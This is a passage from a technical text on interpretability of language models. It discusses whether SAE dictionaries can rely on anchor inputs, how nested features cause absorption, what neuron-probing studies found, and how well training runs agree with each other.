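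Activations in later layers combine features from many groups. The second token of "social security" is part of that two-word phrase, but it also has a part of speech and may belong to a longer phrase, and its context has a language and a topic. A researcher could try to hold the other groups fixed by inserting different two-word phrases into the same French legal sentence. If those groups contributed the same vector each time, that vector would act like the unknown offset b, and the phrases would supply anchors for their own group. This works only to the extent that the other contributions stay constant, and a new phrase usually changes the sentence's topic.

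Feeding the network a single token removes most of the context, but more than one feature may still be active. For example, Dorrell found a GPT-2 feature at layer 6 that was active on every token in the first 40 positions of a text, so it would also be active on very short inputs.

### Features that never occur alone

Some features cannot have an anchor input because their meaning depends on another feature. Suppose the labrador feature is never active without the dog feature. Let **g** be the direction of the dog feature and **l** that of the labrador feature, with strengths z_g and z_l. Suppose also that the dog strength is always at least r times the labrador strength, for some r above zero. The contribution of the two features can then be written as

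z_g **g** + z_l **l** = (z_g − r z_l) **g** + z_l (**l** + r **g**).

Both weights on the right are non-negative, so every combination lies in the cone of **g** and **l** + r**g**. If some input reaches the ratio r, the direction **l** + r**g** is an extreme ray of that cone, while **l** lies outside it. When both features always have strength 1, r is 1 and the extreme direction is **l** + **g**. If **g** and **l** are at right angles, this sum is 45° from the true labrador direction. The data would come close to **l** only if the dog strength could become tiny compared with the labrador strength.

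A dictionary made of **g** and **g** + **l** fits the data exactly and needs one active feature for a labrador instead of two. With directions of unit length, the total strength of the active features falls from 2 to 1.41. A search for extreme rays and a penalty on activity therefore both favor this dictionary. Its "dog" feature is inactive on labradors, so it means "dog other than a labrador".

This is the feature absorption described earlier, which Song and colleagues list, along with feature splitting, among the documented problems that make SAEs differ between runs. Missing anchor inputs for the specific feature would produce absorption, but absorption does not prove that they are missing. The network might represent labradors along a single direction that already includes everything about dogs, in which case the absorbed feature would be the true one.

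Dorrell found no nested pairs among 77 million pairs of GPT-2 features, but this does not settle the question either. An optimal dictionary replaces nested pairs with features that exclude each other, so it can lack nested pairs even if the network's own features are nested.

Splitting can hide a general feature. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that a large model might replace one neuron for text in capital letters with separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code, and shouting on the internet. Suppose instead that a model keeps the general feature and adds the three specific ones, so that any text in capitals activates the general feature and exactly one specific feature. The model then has four features, but its activations have only three extreme directions, each the sum of the general feature and a specific one. None of the four features has an anchor input, and a search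 for extreme rays returns three split features with no sign of a fourth.

Features that are active on a large share of inputs cause a different problem, because they leave fewer inputs on which another feature is active alone. In Song and colleagues' SAE, 33 features are active on between 2.7% and 59% of tokens. If one of them is active on 59%, at most 41% of tokens can be anchors for any other feature. If the 33 features were also independent, at most 17% of tokens would have none of them active. A frequently active feature is less harmful if its strength is nearly constant, since the analyst can then treat it as part of the offset.

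### What probing found about single neurons

Anchor neurons are easier to look for because the analyst can observe each neuron directly. Gurnee and colleagues tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained classifiers to detect each input feature using only a few neurons, and sometimes only one.

For each of 21 compound words, such as "social security", single neurons distinguished the phrase almost perfectly from its two words in other combinations. On a wider range of text, the same neurons responded to many unrelated phrases. Three of these neurons together identified "social security" almost perfectly, because the other phrases they responded to did not overlap. These results were good evidence of superposition in a real language model, and they ruled out these neurons as anchors.

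Neurons that respond to the general context of a text looked more promising. One responded almost only to French, and another distinguished the word "return" in the programming language Go from the same word in other languages. Setting the French neuron to zero in the smallest model increased the prediction loss on French text by 8% on average and barely changed the loss on other text. In the largest model, removing one such neuron increased the loss by only 0.2%.

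Even a very selective neuron may not be an anchor, because it might also respond to features too rare to appear in the test data. One neuron that Gurnee and colleagues studied detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) above 0.95, but titles accounted for less than half of its activity. Most of the rest came from section headings. Such summary statistics easily miss rare features. If a neuron responds to 99% of title tokens and 1% of all others, and one token in a thousand belongs to a title, only 9% of its responses are to titles.

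Gurnee and colleagues call their context neurons apparently monosemantic and say they cannot prove it. More recent work has shifted toward groups of neurons, such as those Shafran and colleagues found for the days of the week. Even a truly dedicated neuron would track only one feature, so an analyst could use it to find inputs that contain French but not to tell which of them are anchor inputs, with no other feature active.

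### Agreement between training runs

If the data determine the dictionary, independent training runs should find the same one. Song and colleagues report that Paulo and Belrose found as few as 30% of features overlapping between runs. For their own TopK SAEs, Song and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.80 between matched features. This is not directly comparable with the 30% figure, because it averages similarity over all features instead of counting the share that overlap. It is also a best case, because they chose the training settings that gave the highest agreement across three runs.

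The average cosine of 0.80 combines very good matches with very poor ones. About 83% of the matched pairs had a cosine above 0.58, while 8% had one below 0.34. When a language model compared descriptions of the paired features on a scale from 1 to 10, pairs with cosines above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those with cosines between 0.19 and 0.34 averaged 3.3.

Agreement was also higher for common features than for rare ones. Scarce anchor inputs could explain this, because a rare feature has fewer chances to occur alone. But a rare feature also has fewer training examples overall, and Song and colleagues found a similar pattern in synthetic data where no input had only one active feature. When their SAEs were too small to represent every feature, most units represented the common ones. The number of units for a group of features grew roughly as the group's frequency to the power 1.4, so a group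 that was twice as common had about 2.6 times as many units.

Runs can find the true features and still have low agreement. In another synthetic test, Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 units for 80 true features. The best matches to the true features had an average cosine of 0.95, but agreement between runs was only 0.77 because the spare units differed. High agreement across the whole dictionary is therefore necessary for recovering the true features only if the dictionary has no spare units.

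Song and colleagues propose agreement between runs as a practical lower bound on how well an SAE has recovered the true features, since it behaved that way in their experiments. Nested features break this bound, so high agreement is not sufficient evidence of recovery either. Suppose the true directions for dogs and labradors are **g** and **l**, at right angles to each other. If every run returns **g** and **g** + **l**, agreement is perfect, but the average cosine with the true directions is only 0.85. The synthetic data could not reveal this problem because its active features were chosen at random, with none nested inside another.

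### Testing with known features

Errors in the dictionary cause errors in the count of active features. In the three-input example at the start, the wrong dictionary had two anchor inputs and the true one had none. The size of the dictionary also affects the count. Dorrell's dictionary of unlimited size uses at most one feature per input, so almost every input looks like an anchor, while a TopK SAE with k = 40 trained on the same activations gives almost none.

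A dictionary can score well on standard evaluations and still not be reliable enough for this purpose. Shi and colleagues describe work by Korznikov and others in which SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on several common measures, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values.

Freyaldenhoven and colleagues avoided part of this problem by testing whether any factorization with anchors fits the interest-rate transcripts. The same kind of test on activations would often be useless under superposition. The pentagon's three-feature rivals have counterparts in any number of dimensions. If strengths have no upper limit and the activations positively span the space, Steinitz's theorem implies that some set of at most 2d activation vectors would pass as anchor inputs. The test could be informative only with a further restriction, such as a limit on total strength.

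Planted dictionaries avoid the circularity because the researcher creates the activations from known features. In one test, Song and colleagues placed 16 random directions in eight dimensions and activated three on each input, so there were no anchor inputs. A TopK SAE still recovered the directions with an average cosine of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for an ordinary SAE. To explain this, they cite a uniqueness theorem that requires a specific set of k·C(m, k)² inputs, which is 940,800 here, but the experiment used only 50,000. So anchors were not necessary in this case, but the theorem does not fully explain why. The experiment also cannot show whether real networks have anchor inputs, because the researchers set the number of active features.

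Jerpelea's experiment with a hidden eight-state variable came closer to a real network. For each state, he pushed the writing model's activations along a known direction. Only one state was active at each token, and he knew which one without relying on a dictionary of the new model. But the tokens also had the ordinary features of language, so none was an anchor input for a planted state.

In the same experiment, the hidden state moved around a ring of eight states, switching only between neighbors. When Jerpelea averaged the new model's activations over all tokens in each state, the eight averages formed a clear ring in the two dimensions with the most variation. But the activations might retain traces of the previous state for several tokens after a switch, which would pull each average toward its neighbors. When he used only tokens from before the first switch in each document, the ring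 disappeared from those two dimensions, although a weaker one remained in others. An input with a single planted state can therefore still produce an activation that mixes two states.
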